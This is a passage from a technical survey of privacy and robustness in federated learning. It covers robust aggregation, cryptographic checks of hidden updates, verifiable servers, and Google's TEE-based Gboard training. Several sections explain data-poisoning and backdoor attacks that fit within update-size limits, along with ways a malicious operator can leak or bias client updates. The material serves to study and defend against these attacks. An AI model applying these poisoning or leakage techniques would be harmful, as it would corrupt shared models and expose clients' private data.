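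With $c = 0.5$, the value they use, the three updates in the earlier example become (0.95, 0.31), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). The second client's update now contributes to the average, and the attacker's update is now a copy of the server's. The average is (0.82, 0.27).

That still moves the second parameter slightly less than FLTrust does, because the copy dilutes the honest clients' contributions. Without the attacker, BR-DRAG would give (0.73, 0.40), so the second client would make a real difference. But an attacker that sent (0, −2) would get (0.5, −0.5), exactly as much influence as the honest client. BR-DRAG uses both of these updates, while FLTrust ignores both. The root dataset contains no information about the second parameter, so the server again has to guess which of the two clients is honest.

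Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, 30% of them malicious. When the attackers reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG was more accurate than FLTrust by 13.4 percentage points in one test and 9.8 in another. In a test with random noise, removing three classes from the root dataset lowered BR-DRAG's accuracy, but it still did better than FLTrust with all the classes. These comparisons may be unfair to FLTrust. Xiao and colleagues' formula for FLTrust keeps the length of each client's update and replaces the direction with the server's, whereas the original does the reverse. If their code followed that formula, their version of FLTrust could have gained almost no information from the clients beyond what was in the root dataset.

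BR-DRAG's server reveals more than FLTrust's because it also sends the reference update to the clients, which lets each client work out how much the server will alter its contribution. But clients can't tell from this update whether it came from clean data, and if the root examples are private, any client could try to reconstruct them from it.

### Handing the judgement to an auditor

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that privacy law makes it difficult for the server to build a root dataset, and proposes that a separate organisation with suitable data judge the updates. The server forwards every client's update to this auditor. The auditor trains on its own root dataset, scores and rescales the updates much as in FLTrust, and returns them for the server to average. An earlier system, FL-Auditor, divided the work the same way.

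FL-OA also has clients train in a way that keeps their updates more alike, and its auditor scores only 30% of each update's entries, chosen because they are large and unlike other clients' entries. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when clients had very different data and attackers sent random noise.

| | No attackers | Half the clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 74.0% | 34.4% |
| FL-Auditor | 74.0% | 33.8% |
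| FL-OA | 79.5% | 63.0% |

FL-Auditor did no better than FLTrust, as expected, because moving the root dataset to another organisation doesn't make it more representative. FL-OA's advantage must come from the other two changes. In this setting, Zhang and colleagues describe a root dataset of 382 images, 79% of them from one class. FLTrust still reached 74% without attackers, whereas in the original experiments it failed completely when 80% of the root dataset came from one class. The amount of imbalance FLTrust can tolerate therefore seems to depend on the rest of the set-up, so an operator can't rely on a fixed threshold.

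With an auditor, the server would no longer choose the root data, which could matter to clients who suspect the operator of favouring some of them. But the server still decides which updates to forward and does the final averaging, and clients see no more of either step than before. Zhang and colleagues assume the server is honest because it started the training, and the auditor is honest because of legal regulation and its reputation. Clients would have to trust two organisations with their updates instead of one, and either could try to reconstruct their data.

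## Filtering hidden updates and proving the server did it correctly

The filters described so far need to read every update, which secure aggregation prevents. *FORTA* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge, because resilience against Byzantine clients "requires visibility into updates".

A filter rarely needs everything in an update. FLTrust, for example, scores a client from just two numbers, the update's length and its similarity to the server's own update. Cryptography can let the server compute such numbers without seeing the rest of the update, or let a client prove that its hidden update meets some condition. Other methods let clients check the server.

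### Computing a similarity from shares

*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) runs FLTrust on hidden updates. Each client splits its update into secret shares and gives one set to each of the other clients. The server does the same with its own update, which it computes from a root dataset. The clients then do the arithmetic on the shares.

Each client first rescales its update to the length of the server's. Suppose a client's rescaled update is (3, 4) and the server's is (5, 0), so both have length 5. The client hides its 3 in the line 3 + 2x, which has height 3 at x = 0, and its 4 in the line 4 − x. The server hides its 5 in 5 + x and its 0 in 3x. Three other clients, the helpers, receive the heights of these lines at x = 1, 2 and 3 respectively as their shares. Each helper multiplies its share of each client coordinate by its share of the matching server coordinate, then adds the two products.

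| Helper | Shares of the client's update | Shares of the server's update | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 5, 3 | 6, 3 | 30 + 9 = 39 |
| x = 2 | 7, 2 | 7, 6 | 49 + 12 = 61 |
| x = 3 | 9, 1 | 8, 9 | 72 + 9 = 81 |

Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, and the only parabola through these three points has height 15 at x = 0. This height is the dot product of the two updates, 3 × 5 + 4 × 0. Dividing it by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, gives a similarity of 0.6. As with the shares in secure aggregation, a single point reveals neither the 3 nor the 4.

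If each parameter has its own polynomial, every client must send every other client one share per parameter. BREA, an earlier system that compares hidden updates by their distances, works this way. With 300 clients and 1.6 million parameters, each client transfers 1.9 GB per round. RFLPA packs several parameters into each polynomial, and more when there are more clients, so its traffic stays at about 82.5 MB per client with either 300 or 600 clients. An ordinary update for a model of this size would take roughly 6 MB each way.

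Packing creates its own leak because the products come out in groups, which would reveal partial sums of the dot product to the server. In an example by Mai and colleagues, the partial sums are 0, 15 and −9, while the dot product is 6. The clients prevent this leak by splitting their results into new shares and adding up the groups before sending anything to the server.

The server turns the similarities into trust scores and sends them to all the clients, so each client learns its own score, unlike in FLTrust. Each client then uses the scores to compute a weighted sum of the shares it holds, and the server reconstructs the combined update from these sums.

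### What the server still learns

The algorithm from Mai and colleagues gives the server every update's squared length and its dot product with the server's update, before negative values are set to zero. This is slightly more than the trust scores and the combined update, which they state are all the server learns. In the example, the server can work out from the dot product of 15 that the client's first parameter is 3, and then from the length that the second is either 4 or −4. With 1.6 million parameters, two numbers normally reveal very little. But a malicious server could read a single entry from every client by choosing an update in which only that entry is nonzero. The clients would not notice, because they hold only shares of the server's update.

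The trust scores are a bigger weakness because the protocol doesn't require the server to prove that it announced the right ones. If the server gives one client a score of 1 and everyone else 0, the weighted sum that the clients help it reconstruct is that one client's update. Clients could refuse to continue when so few scores are positive, but the protocol doesn't require this, and a server could get around the check by using tiny scores instead of zeros.

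Fake clients are dangerous here too. In the main experiments, which had 100 clients per round, any 31 clients could pool their shares of an update and learn nothing, but 41 could reconstruct it. A server that controls 41 clients can therefore read every honest update. The threshold can't be much higher, because multiplying shares doubles the degree of the polynomial, just as multiplying two lines gave a parabola, and the server then needs about twice as many clients to recover the result.

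### Why RFLPA still needs clean data

With 30% of clients sending random numbers, RFLPA reached 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 13% for plain averaging. Without attackers, it reached 74%, two points below plain averaging. A round with 100 clients took each client 3.4 minutes of computation and the server 6.7 minutes. Three systems based on homomorphic encryption took the server 30 to 37 hours.

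Secret sharing hides the updates but does not show which are honest, so RFLPA still needs a representative root dataset, as FLTrust does. Mai and colleagues used 200 clean examples, which they consider feasible for most organisations. They also tried two methods that need no root dataset. One of them, Krum, works on shares because it needs only distances, but it took the server almost five times as long with 100 clients and brings back the problem of discarding honest clients with unusual data.

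The other option is to compare each client's model with the current shared model and reject it if the similarity is negative. On handwritten digits with 30% attackers, this gave 91% accuracy, compared with 32% for averaging. But the attackers sent huge random numbers. A moderately harmful model would probably pass, because every client starts from the shared model and its update would still closely resemble it. Medians and trimmed means are harder to adapt because they require sorting, and Mai and colleagues leave them to future work.

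### Proving that a hidden update is small

In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), the server learns only the total of the clients' updates, as in ordinary secure aggregation, and each client proves that its own update stays within a size limit. Clients do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

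The client first commits to each parameter $w$ by sending $g^{w}h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is random. The random part prevents anyone from finding $w$ by trying out values, and the client can't change $w$ afterwards. Commitments also add up:

$$g^{3}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{4}h^{r_2} = g^{7}h^{r_1+r_2} .$$

The server can multiply all the clients' commitments and recover the total. A client can prove that a hidden number lies between 0 and 7 by committing to the number's three binary digits and proving that each is 0 or 1. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a method that compresses many such proofs into one short proof. The limit can apply to each parameter or to the length of the whole update.

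When the limit applies to each parameter, the server can check a random sample of them, chosen after the client has committed. If 0.5% of the parameters exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a one in a hundred million chance of missing them all, however large the model is. An attacker who exceeds the limit in only a handful of parameters would probably escape detection, but could do less damage.

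With this shortcut, a round of training took 131 seconds for an image model with 273,000 parameters, compared with 21 seconds for secure aggregation alone. The relative increase was smaller for a text model with 818,000 parameters, from 881 to 1,114 seconds, because training itself took up most of the time. Traffic grew about 25-fold in both cases.

### Attacks that fit inside the limit

Limiting the size of updates stops an attacker from overpowering the average with one enormous update. Lycklama and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes an image model classify green cars as birds. Without a limit, one malicious client out of 40 planted the backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 100. With a suitable limit, every version of the single-round attack failed. Even when the attacker took part in every round, the backdoor worked less than 10% of the time.

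With rare inputs, however, the same attacker could plant a backdoor without breaking the limit. After about 500 rounds, the model labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks half the time. On handwritten digits, it took about 75 rounds to make the model read European-style sevens as ones. Honest clients have few or no such pictures, so their updates hardly correct the error. The attacker can even create a rare input by adding a small pattern of pixels to ordinary pictures. It doesn't have to manipulate its update, because training normally on mislabelled pictures also works.

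Tightening the limit would not solve this because it would also prevent the model from learning honest clients' rare examples. Robust aggregation rules have the same problem with hospitals whose data is unusual.

Lycklama and colleagues consider sustained attacks unlikely in practice because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the phones to take part often enough. That argument is reasonable for phones, but a malicious hospital would normally take part in every round.

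### Richer filters on hidden updates

EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) also checks hidden updates with a single server, but it isn't restricted to size limits. In *MUDGUARD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it as combining existing robust rules, such as FLTrust, with secure aggregation, and add that it assumes an honest majority of clients. According to Kasyap and colleagues, it doesn't protect against a malicious server or let anyone verify the server's work.

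MUDGUARD, a system by Wang and colleagues, can withstand a malicious majority of clients because it doesn't have to decide which clients are honest. Each client reduces its update to plus and minus signs and splits these into shares for several servers. The servers jointly compute how similar the hidden updates are, group the clients into clusters, and return a separate model to each cluster. If ten honest clients fall into one cluster and fifteen attackers into another, the honest clients get a model built without the attackers' updates. In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy under some attacks was within one percentage point of accuracy without attackers.

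This works only if honest clients' updates resemble one another. A children's hospital whose updates differ from everyone else's might be put in its own cluster and get a model trained only on its own patients. Clusters were also unreliable early in training, when some attackers' updates still looked normal. Most of the servers must also be honest. Lycklama and colleagues, who spoke with companies, report that organisations have struggled to set up servers that clients can trust not to collude.

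Kasyap and colleagues' PRoVeFL uses two or more servers, only one of which needs to be honest. It runs Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates. To sort values, the servers decrypt only the difference between two values, multiplied by a secret number. If the values are 3 and 5 and the secret number is 7, the servers see −14, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. Clients who collude with a server could calculate the secret number from their own values, so the protocol also adds random amounts too small to change the order.

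The amount of communication depends heavily on the aggregation rule. For 100 clients and a model with 100,000 parameters, Krum required 13 GB, the trimmed mean 2.3 GB and FLTrust 0.26 GB.

### Checking the server's total

None of this protects clients from a server that computes the right total and then sends back something else. Clients could detect this if they had a short fingerprint of the correct total. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) obtains this fingerprint by multiplying every update by the same random list of numbers.

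Suppose three clients have the updates (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 0), which add up to (12, 3), and the random list is (2, 7). The first client computes 2 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 13, and the others get 24 and 8. These check values add up to 45, and the true total gives the same result, since 2 × 12 + 7 × 3 = 45. If the server returned (12, 4), the clients would get 52 instead of 45 and reject the total.

A server that knew the list in advance could cheat by returning (19, 1), which also gives 45. Earlier systems therefore had to keep the list secret from the server, and a single leak would defeat them. In EIFL, the clients generate the list by feeding the server's answer into a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable code. If the server alters its answer, the list changes too. Clients mask their check values before exchanging them, so the values don't reveal the updates.

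A cheating server can test altered answers in private, and it needs only about as many attempts as there are possible check values to find one that passes. Liao and colleagues overestimate this work when they argue that the server would have to search through every possible model. The method is safe only if the check values and the random list consist of long numbers. Longer numbers would add little traffic because each client sends only one check value per round.

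With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, verification added about 0.17 seconds to the almost nine seconds each client otherwise spent computing in a round, and 8 KB to the 937 KB each client transferred. EIFL also hides the finished model from the server, because the clients remove the last masks themselves.

In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026), two servers check each other's results using short tags whose length doesn't depend on the model's size. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) uses backdoors, an attacker's technique, to test the server. In each round, one secretly chosen client plants a harmless backdoor in its update and checks whether the new model responds to it. If it doesn't, the server probably dropped or changed that update.

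The second approach needs very little cryptography, but it tests only one client's contribution at a time. If the server always drops the same one of ten clients, there is a 12% chance that 20 rounds will pass without that client being tested. A filter that removes backdoors would also remove the test, so the approach suits a server that is supposed to compute a plain average.

### Proving that the server filtered correctly

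A server that filters updates could compute a correct total after rejecting the wrong clients, so the filtering needs to be checked too. In PRoVeFL, the servers check each other's filtering. Clients publish commitments to their parameters, and each server compares the other's results with these commitments. If a check fails, the honest server refuses to help with decryption and the round stops. The clients don't verify anything themselves, so they must trust that at least one server is honest.

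The commitments may also undermine the encryption. As Kasyap and colleagues describe them, they have the form $g^{w}$, without the random part that RoFL includes. A parameter stored in 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could recover it from its commitment by trying them all. Lycklama and colleagues use this kind of search to recover the total in RoFL, and it takes less than half a second for a model of 262,000 parameters.

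*Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lets anyone audit the filtering after training. The server filters much as in FLTrust, keeping the updates whose similarity to its own update is positive. It then publishes disguised versions of all the updates on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

The disguise preserves the result of the test. Suppose a client's update is (3, 4) and the server's is (4, 3), so their dot product is 24. The server multiplies the client's numbers by 2 and its own by 3, and reverses the sign of the second entry in both. The public record shows (6, −8) and (12, −9), whose dot product is 144. Because 144 is positive, an auditor can confirm that the server was right to keep the update. A second set of disguised updates, with masks that cancel out, lets the auditor check the average.

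In this example, the published 6 and −8 have the same relative sizes as the original 3 and 4, and the entries in a real update also keep their relative sizes. This is a weakness, because anyone can see which parameters a client's data changed most, although not in which direction.

The audit is mainly for customers who pay to use the finished model. Zeng and colleagues assume that the participants who supply the data can trust the server, which receives their updates in readable form.

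The table compares the systems whose costs are known in most detail.

| System | Largest model timed | Main cost per round | Who must behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLPA, Mai and colleagues | 1.6 million parameters | 82.5 MB per client | The server, when it announces scores; most clients |
| RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues | 818,000 | 25 times the traffic of secure aggregation | The server, for a correct result |
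| PRoVeFL, Kasyap and colleagues | 818,000 | 0.26 to 13 GB with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters | At least one server |
| EIFL, Liao and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.17 seconds and 8 KB per client for verification | All clients |

These models are small. The version of Gemma used in the reconstruction attacks described earlier has 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest of them. If RFLPA's traffic grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each client would transfer about 200 GB per round.

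### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of aggregation shows that the server applied the stated rule to the submitted updates and got the published result. This prevents a server that promised a median from making up the result, but it guarantees only that the calculation was done correctly.

Proof that the server averaged the updates correctly doesn't cover the inputs. A client that labels Southwest planes as trucks and then trains normally submits a valid update, and the server can prove that it averaged this update correctly. EIFL's guarantee also fails if even one client helps the server, since that client can adjust its check value to fit a false total. Liao and colleagues exclude this case because earlier work showed that it makes verification infeasible.

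A server may also execute a bad rule correctly. In the skin lesion federation, the weighted median always returned the values of the largest centre, and a proof would have confirmed in every round that the server had computed it correctly. With FLTrust, a server could publish a commitment to its root dataset and prove that it used the same data throughout, but clients still wouldn't know whether the data included examples of their patients' diseases.

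The proof also doesn't cover the choice of participants. The server that left out truck clients in Wu and colleagues' experiment would have passed the check, because it averaged the remaining updates correctly. EIFL similarly verifies the total over the clients that the server lists as still connected. A client can see that a name is missing from the list, but can't tell whether that client lost its connection or the server ignored it.

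## Google's Gboard system: letting outsiders verify the server

Cryptographic proofs can show that a server followed its rule, but mostly for small models. For its Android keyboard, Gboard, Google instead runs the server's program inside hardware meant to keep Google itself out, and publishes the program so that outsiders can inspect it.

### The earlier system

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates federated learning for Gboard to a proof of concept in 2017, and formal guarantees of differential privacy to 2022. Phones uploaded gradients, which Google protected with masking protocols and noise. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) stresses that what users typed stayed on the phone.

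According to Daly and colleagues, phone owners could opt out or, with substantial effort, check that their phones masked the updates, but could not verify anything that ran on the server.

### What the hardware can prove

The new system, which Google published in September 2026, relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Google uses server processors from AMD and Intel that can isolate a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. The processor is also designed to stop the administrator from altering the program while it runs.

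Attestation is proof of which program is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's version works. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first piece of software it loads. That piece hashes the next one, and so on up to the application. The processor signs the result with a key that the chip maker vouches for, and the signed statement also covers the application's public encryption key. Someone who encrypts data with that key therefore knows which program can read it.

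A hash doesn't show what a program does, so Google also publishes the source code and the build instructions. Anyone who follows the instructions should get the same file, and so the same hash. If that hash matches the one in the signed statement, the published code is the code that is running. Eichner and colleagues say that the first piece of software is small enough for one expert to read in full.

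### From a phone to a finished model

Training involves many machines, and a phone would have to stay connected to check them all, so the phone checks only one service, which then checks the others.

This key service is a group of TEEs that creates encryption keys and keeps the matching decryption keys in its memory. Before a phone uploads anything, it receives a public key, the key service's attestation and an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data. In the Gboard system, the policy contains the training program's full Python code and the hashes of the software that runs it. The phone verifies the attestation and checks that a public log includes both the key service's software and the policy. It then encrypts its data, binds the encrypted data to the policy so that nobody can substitute a different policy, and uploads the data to ordinary storage.

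Training can start days later. A TEE called the root requests the decryption keys from the key service, which releases them only if the root's attestation matches the policy. The root can share the work among other TEEs after checking them in the same way. Only the root can release unencrypted results.

Daly and colleagues make whoever writes the training program responsible for limiting each contribution and adding enough noise for differential privacy, which the hardware itself does not enforce. Google sees only differentially private results because the program in the policy releases nothing else, and an outsider has to read that program to confirm this.

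The system must also prevent Google from running the program repeatedly. Suppose a true total is 100 and two runs with different noise give 93 and 109. Their average, 101, is closer to the true total than either result, and averaging more runs would cancel out more of the noise. The key service therefore records how far each program has got. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time. The operator can't erase this record by restarting the key service, because that would also destroy the decryption keys.

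### The public log

Without a public log, Google could show one policy to researchers and another to everyone else. Google therefore records its policies in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit. Operators can add entries to the log but can't secretly remove them. Phones accept a policy only if it comes with signed proof that it is in the log, so anyone who monitors the log can find every policy that any phone could have accepted, even without owning a phone. Eichner and colleagues also describe a simpler version in which each phone keeps its own record of the policies it has accepted, but researchers might then have to examine every phone to be sure they had found every policy.

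The log makes a bad policy visible but does not block it. A phone can check that Google has signed and published a program, but not that the program adds its noise correctly. If the program had a flaw, millions of phones might upload their data before an auditor noticed.

### Is this still federated learning?

Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of gradients, although the first Gboard papers presented federated learning as a way to avoid uploading training data. In 2024 Google's researchers proposed a new definition of federated learning that no longer depends on where the data are stored. Under it, clients keep control over their data, which programs may use the data and how those programs anonymise the results.

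There is a good argument for the change. Gradients were never a safe substitute for data, as the reconstruction attacks show, and a phone that sent one had no control over what the server did with it. Fake clients, which can defeat secure aggregation, are less of a threat to privacy in the new system because the program limits the size of each contribution and adds enough noise to hide any one of them, even if all the others are fake. The server also no longer sends phones a model to train, so it can't send one of them an altered model. The operator can still load a starting model of its choice into the TEE, but it sees only noisy results.

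The argument against the change is that an attacker who breaks a TEE could read the text directly, whereas one who broke the earlier system would have obtained gradients and might have reconstructed some of the text from them. Google deletes the decryption keys after a set time to limit this risk, but outsiders cannot verify the deletion because a TEE has no trustworthy clock. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that phones refuse to upload if the key service's clock is badly wrong. The operator could still slow the clock after the upload to keep the data readable for longer.

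The new definition would be an even bigger change for hospitals. Eichner and colleagues suggest that institutions could process their data centrally in TEEs instead of each running its own part of the training. That would save a lot of work, but hospitals would have to let encrypted patient records leave their premises, and they often join a federation to avoid doing so.

### What the experiments found

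The new system reached more phones. In the Japanese federation described earlier, 8.5 million phones contributed over 38 days. For the new version of that model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones rarely failed to finish because preparing an upload takes much less work than training. Most phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

Each version used 19.5 million contributions, an average of 2.3 for each phone that took part in the old system and 1.1 for each upload in the new one. The lower average helps privacy because the noise must hide everything a phone contributes over the whole training run. The program also has all the uploads before it starts, so it can use them equally often and space out repeated uses as far as possible.

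Daly and colleagues measured the benefit on an English model. They state the privacy budget in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy with a single parameter $\rho$. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy. The noise multiplier is the strength of the noise relative to the largest contribution the program allows.

| English model after 5,000 rounds | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds one phone could contribute to | 8 | 3 |
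| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for a budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

For the same guarantee, the new system needs little more than half the noise.

Google then tested new English models on Gboard users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best one had a budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in use at the time. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

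A budget three times smaller sounds like a bigger improvement than it is. A standard formula converts $\rho$ into the more familiar $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)} .$$

If $\delta$ is one in ten billion, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 8.3 to 4.7, which is a real gain but still not a very strong guarantee. According to the paper's abstract, the new models are also more accurate, but the live test showed equal usability, and the paper gives no accuracy scores for that test. Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model, so better settings might improve the results.

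All these models are small, with at most 10 million parameters. Larger ones would probably need graphics processors that can also work as TEEs. In October 2025 Cheu and colleagues were adding support for such processors to Google's analytics system, which uses the same key service.

### Who does the checking

A user can now look up the policy for a Gboard model, read the training program, build the server software and compare its hash with the one in the log. Hardly any users will do this. The phone checks the signatures and log entries automatically, but users depend on experts to read the program and judge whether it protects privacy.

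Daly and colleagues explain what outside auditors can inspect but don't name any who have done so. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review parts of a related system, Private AI Compute, which runs large models for phones in protected hardware. The review (NCC Group, 2025) included the code that checks programs against the system's log, but it didn't cover the Gboard training program.

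Phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor before they accept a policy. This would stop a bad program before any data reached it. Eichner and colleagues consider this promising, but Google's production system did not use it when they revised their paper in March 2025.

The phone's own software is harder to verify than the server's. Google publishes the code that performs the checks, but TEEs are not widely available on phones, and the apps that include this code may be proprietary. So it is harder for an owner to confirm that the phone runs the published code than to read it.

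### What remains on trust

Verification starts with a chip maker's signature. If AMD or Intel signed a false statement, or someone stole the signing key, a phone could encrypt its data for a program whose data Google can read. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the service provider do not collude. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD's security firmware and Intel's corresponding modules as open to inspection, but reading that code does not show whether the chip itself works as described.

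Google's design also does not aim to protect against physical attacks on the servers, which matters because the company that clients are meant to be protected from may also own the building. Eichner and colleagues justify this exclusion by saying that such attacks require great sophistication and have no known remedy. They also exclude flaws in the processor itself. In *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a blog post about the analytics system, Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) say that Google's claim to prove what code it runs is "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

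Clients must also trust that the log's operator keeps its signing key secure, and that the published code has no serious errors. Google may load secret settings into the TEE, or a secret program that processes each person's data separately before the noise is added. Neither weakens the formal guarantee, because differential privacy limits what the result reveals about each person, whatever their data look like. But an auditor can't tell from the public code everything Google is trying to learn.

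### Side channels

A TEE hides the contents of its memory, but an observer may still see how long an encrypted message is, when a machine sends it or how much memory the program uses. These indirect clues are called side channels. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, all at Google, looked for side channels in their own platform that an insider could use to get around differential privacy.

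In the analytics system, several TEEs count answers by category and send their tables to another TEE, which adds the noise. A table with more categories makes a longer message. If an insider fills the table with fake answers in known categories and adds one real person's answer, the message's length shows whether that answer belongs to a new category. Memory use can reveal the same thing, because the program reserves more space when a table grows.

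The remedy for message length is random padding. If the true length is $v$, the program sends a message of length

$$\max(v,\; v + \tau + \eta),$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed extra length and $\eta$ is random noise that may be negative. A message of 200 bytes and one of 220 might then both come out at 700, so the observer can't tell which it was. Bell-Clark and colleagues have built this defence into Google's public code. Its relative cost halved each time the number of categories doubled. For memory, they propose a table that grows at slightly random moments, so that the growth no longer reveals exactly how many categories it holds.

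The study leaves four other side channels to future research: the timing of messages, the memory locations a program reads or writes, the parts of its code that run, and the changes in its encrypted memory. Observing some of these requires full control of the host machine, which an operator has. The study also covers only totals by category, not model training. Message length probably matters less in training, because every gradient of a given model has the same number of entries, but the time a machine takes may still depend on the text it is processing.

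Other Google researchers expect people to keep finding new side channels and therefore don't want to rely on TEEs alone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a service that adds up encrypted values inside a TEE. Each individual's data stays encrypted even there, so breaking the hardware wouldn't be enough to read it. But this service computes totals for analytics and can't run an arbitrary training program. It also gives up one of the main attractions of a TEE, the ability to run a program that examines each contribution.

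### Filtering inside the hardware

In principle, a TEE can filter updates without exposing them to the operator, because the program inside can decrypt the updates, compare them and release only the result. *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (Hashemi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed running Multi-Krum this way. Attestation would also show clients that the server had used Multi-Krum and not another rule.

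Speed was the difficulty, because Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates (2,016 comparisons for 64 clients and 8,128 for 128) and Hashemi and colleagues' TEE could not use a graphics processor. They therefore had the TEE disguise the updates and send them to two ordinary graphics processors. The TEE adds a random number to each update for one processor and subtracts the same number from that update for the other.

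Suppose two updates are 3 and 5, and their random numbers are 10 and 14. The first processor receives 13 and 19 and computes a squared distance of 36. The second receives −7 and −9 and computes 4. The sum, 40, is twice the true squared distance (4) plus twice the squared distance between the random numbers (16). The TEE chooses random numbers that make this second part the same for every pair of clients, so it doesn't affect which updates are closest together.

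This was more than six times as fast as doing all the work inside the TEE. But the data sent to the two processors must be kept apart, because anyone with both values could average 13 and −7 to get 3, the first client's update. In the experiment, both processors were in the same server, so a dishonest operator could have combined their data. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the operator follows the protocol. Graphics processors with their own TEEs could make the disguise unnecessary.

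Running a robust rule inside a TEE does not make it better at filtering out attacks. Wu and colleagues write that standard robust rules inside a TEE can readily neutralise attacks by clients, but this is too optimistic because these rules perform poorly when clients' data differ.

### Does Google filter poisoned data?

The papers on Google's system describe no filter for poisoned data. The training program limits how much each upload can change the model, as differential privacy requires, and then adds noise. Bell-Clark and colleagues mention that people may craft malicious uploads and that differential privacy accounts for this, by which they mean that such uploads can't expose anyone else's data. They don't claim that the model will remain accurate.

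The limit still gives some protection. In a round of 6,500 contributions, a single upload can move a plain average by at most 1/6,500 of the maximum length. The TEE also now computes the gradients from text that the phones send, so a malicious phone can send any text but can't submit arbitrary numbers as a gradient.

Many malicious phones could still do harm, because their small contributions add up. If 650 of the 6,500 were malicious, they could move the average by up to a tenth of the maximum length. A size limit also failed to stop the backdoors for rare inputs described earlier, some of which needed only normal training on wrongly labelled examples. The keyboard equivalent might be a group of phones that all type the same false completion after a rare phrase.

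The policy can contain any Python program, so Google could add a filter whose rules outsiders could read. But the filter would complicate the proof of differential privacy. If one person's data can change which other people's data the filter accepts, that person may affect the result by more than the size of a single contribution, and the noise must also hide that larger effect.

### Choosing the clients from outside

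The program in a TEE receives everything through the operator. The operator can withhold messages and, if the TEE has no protected record of its progress, restart the program from an old saved state. *DIST-FL* (Wu et al.) shows how an operator can use these powers to influence training without reading or changing anything inside the hardware.

If the TEE picks the participants at random, the operator can restart the TEE until it picks a set the operator wants, as in the experiment that excluded clients with pictures of trucks. The operator can also harm the model by withholding messages. In a test on handwritten digits, each round was supposed to use 50 clients, and the model got worse as the operator let fewer of their updates through, down to 10.

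Restarting the calculation can also expose individual updates, with Krum as well as with plain averages. The operator reruns the calculation without one client. If the result changes, Krum had selected that client's update. The operator can then exclude that client permanently and repeat the process to obtain the next update. A filter in a TEE therefore needs protection against restarts, and probably noise as well, or it may reveal the updates that the TEE is supposed to hide.

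Wu and colleagues propose dividing the work among several servers with TEEs, most of which must be honest. With five servers, up to two may be malicious. The server that leads a round must collect lists of received updates from three servers, so at least one list comes from an honest server. The leader must include every listed update, and the other servers send it any that it lacks, so it can't ignore a client whose update has reached that honest server. The servers also record each round's encrypted result in a shared ledger before releasing it, which prevents anyone from replaying the round.

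In tests with 50 servers in three data centres and up to 3,400 clients, DIST-FL was about as fast as a single TEE. However, Wu and colleagues assume that there are no fake clients and that most servers are honest, and they do not address side channels.

Wu and colleagues judged Google's 2024 design to be safe against replay but not against biased selection. The same seems largely true of the September 2026 system. The training program chooses the uploads for each round inside the TEE, and the key service's record prevents the operator from releasing a round twice. But the operator still stores the encrypted uploads and passes them to the program, so it could leave out, for instance, everything that arrived at certain hours. Daly and colleagues describe no way for a phone to verify that its upload was passed on.

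The operator can also see which uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. If the system hid which uploads were used, the same amount of noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee, because the operator would not know in which rounds to look for a particular person's influence. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding this by shuffling the uploads verifiably, or by having the program request more uploads than it uses.

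Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service does not block fake uploads either. The noise would still protect each person's typing if Google added fake uploads or withheld real ones. But the model could become worse for some users, and the public log would not show why, because it lists the programs that may run, not the data Google gives them.
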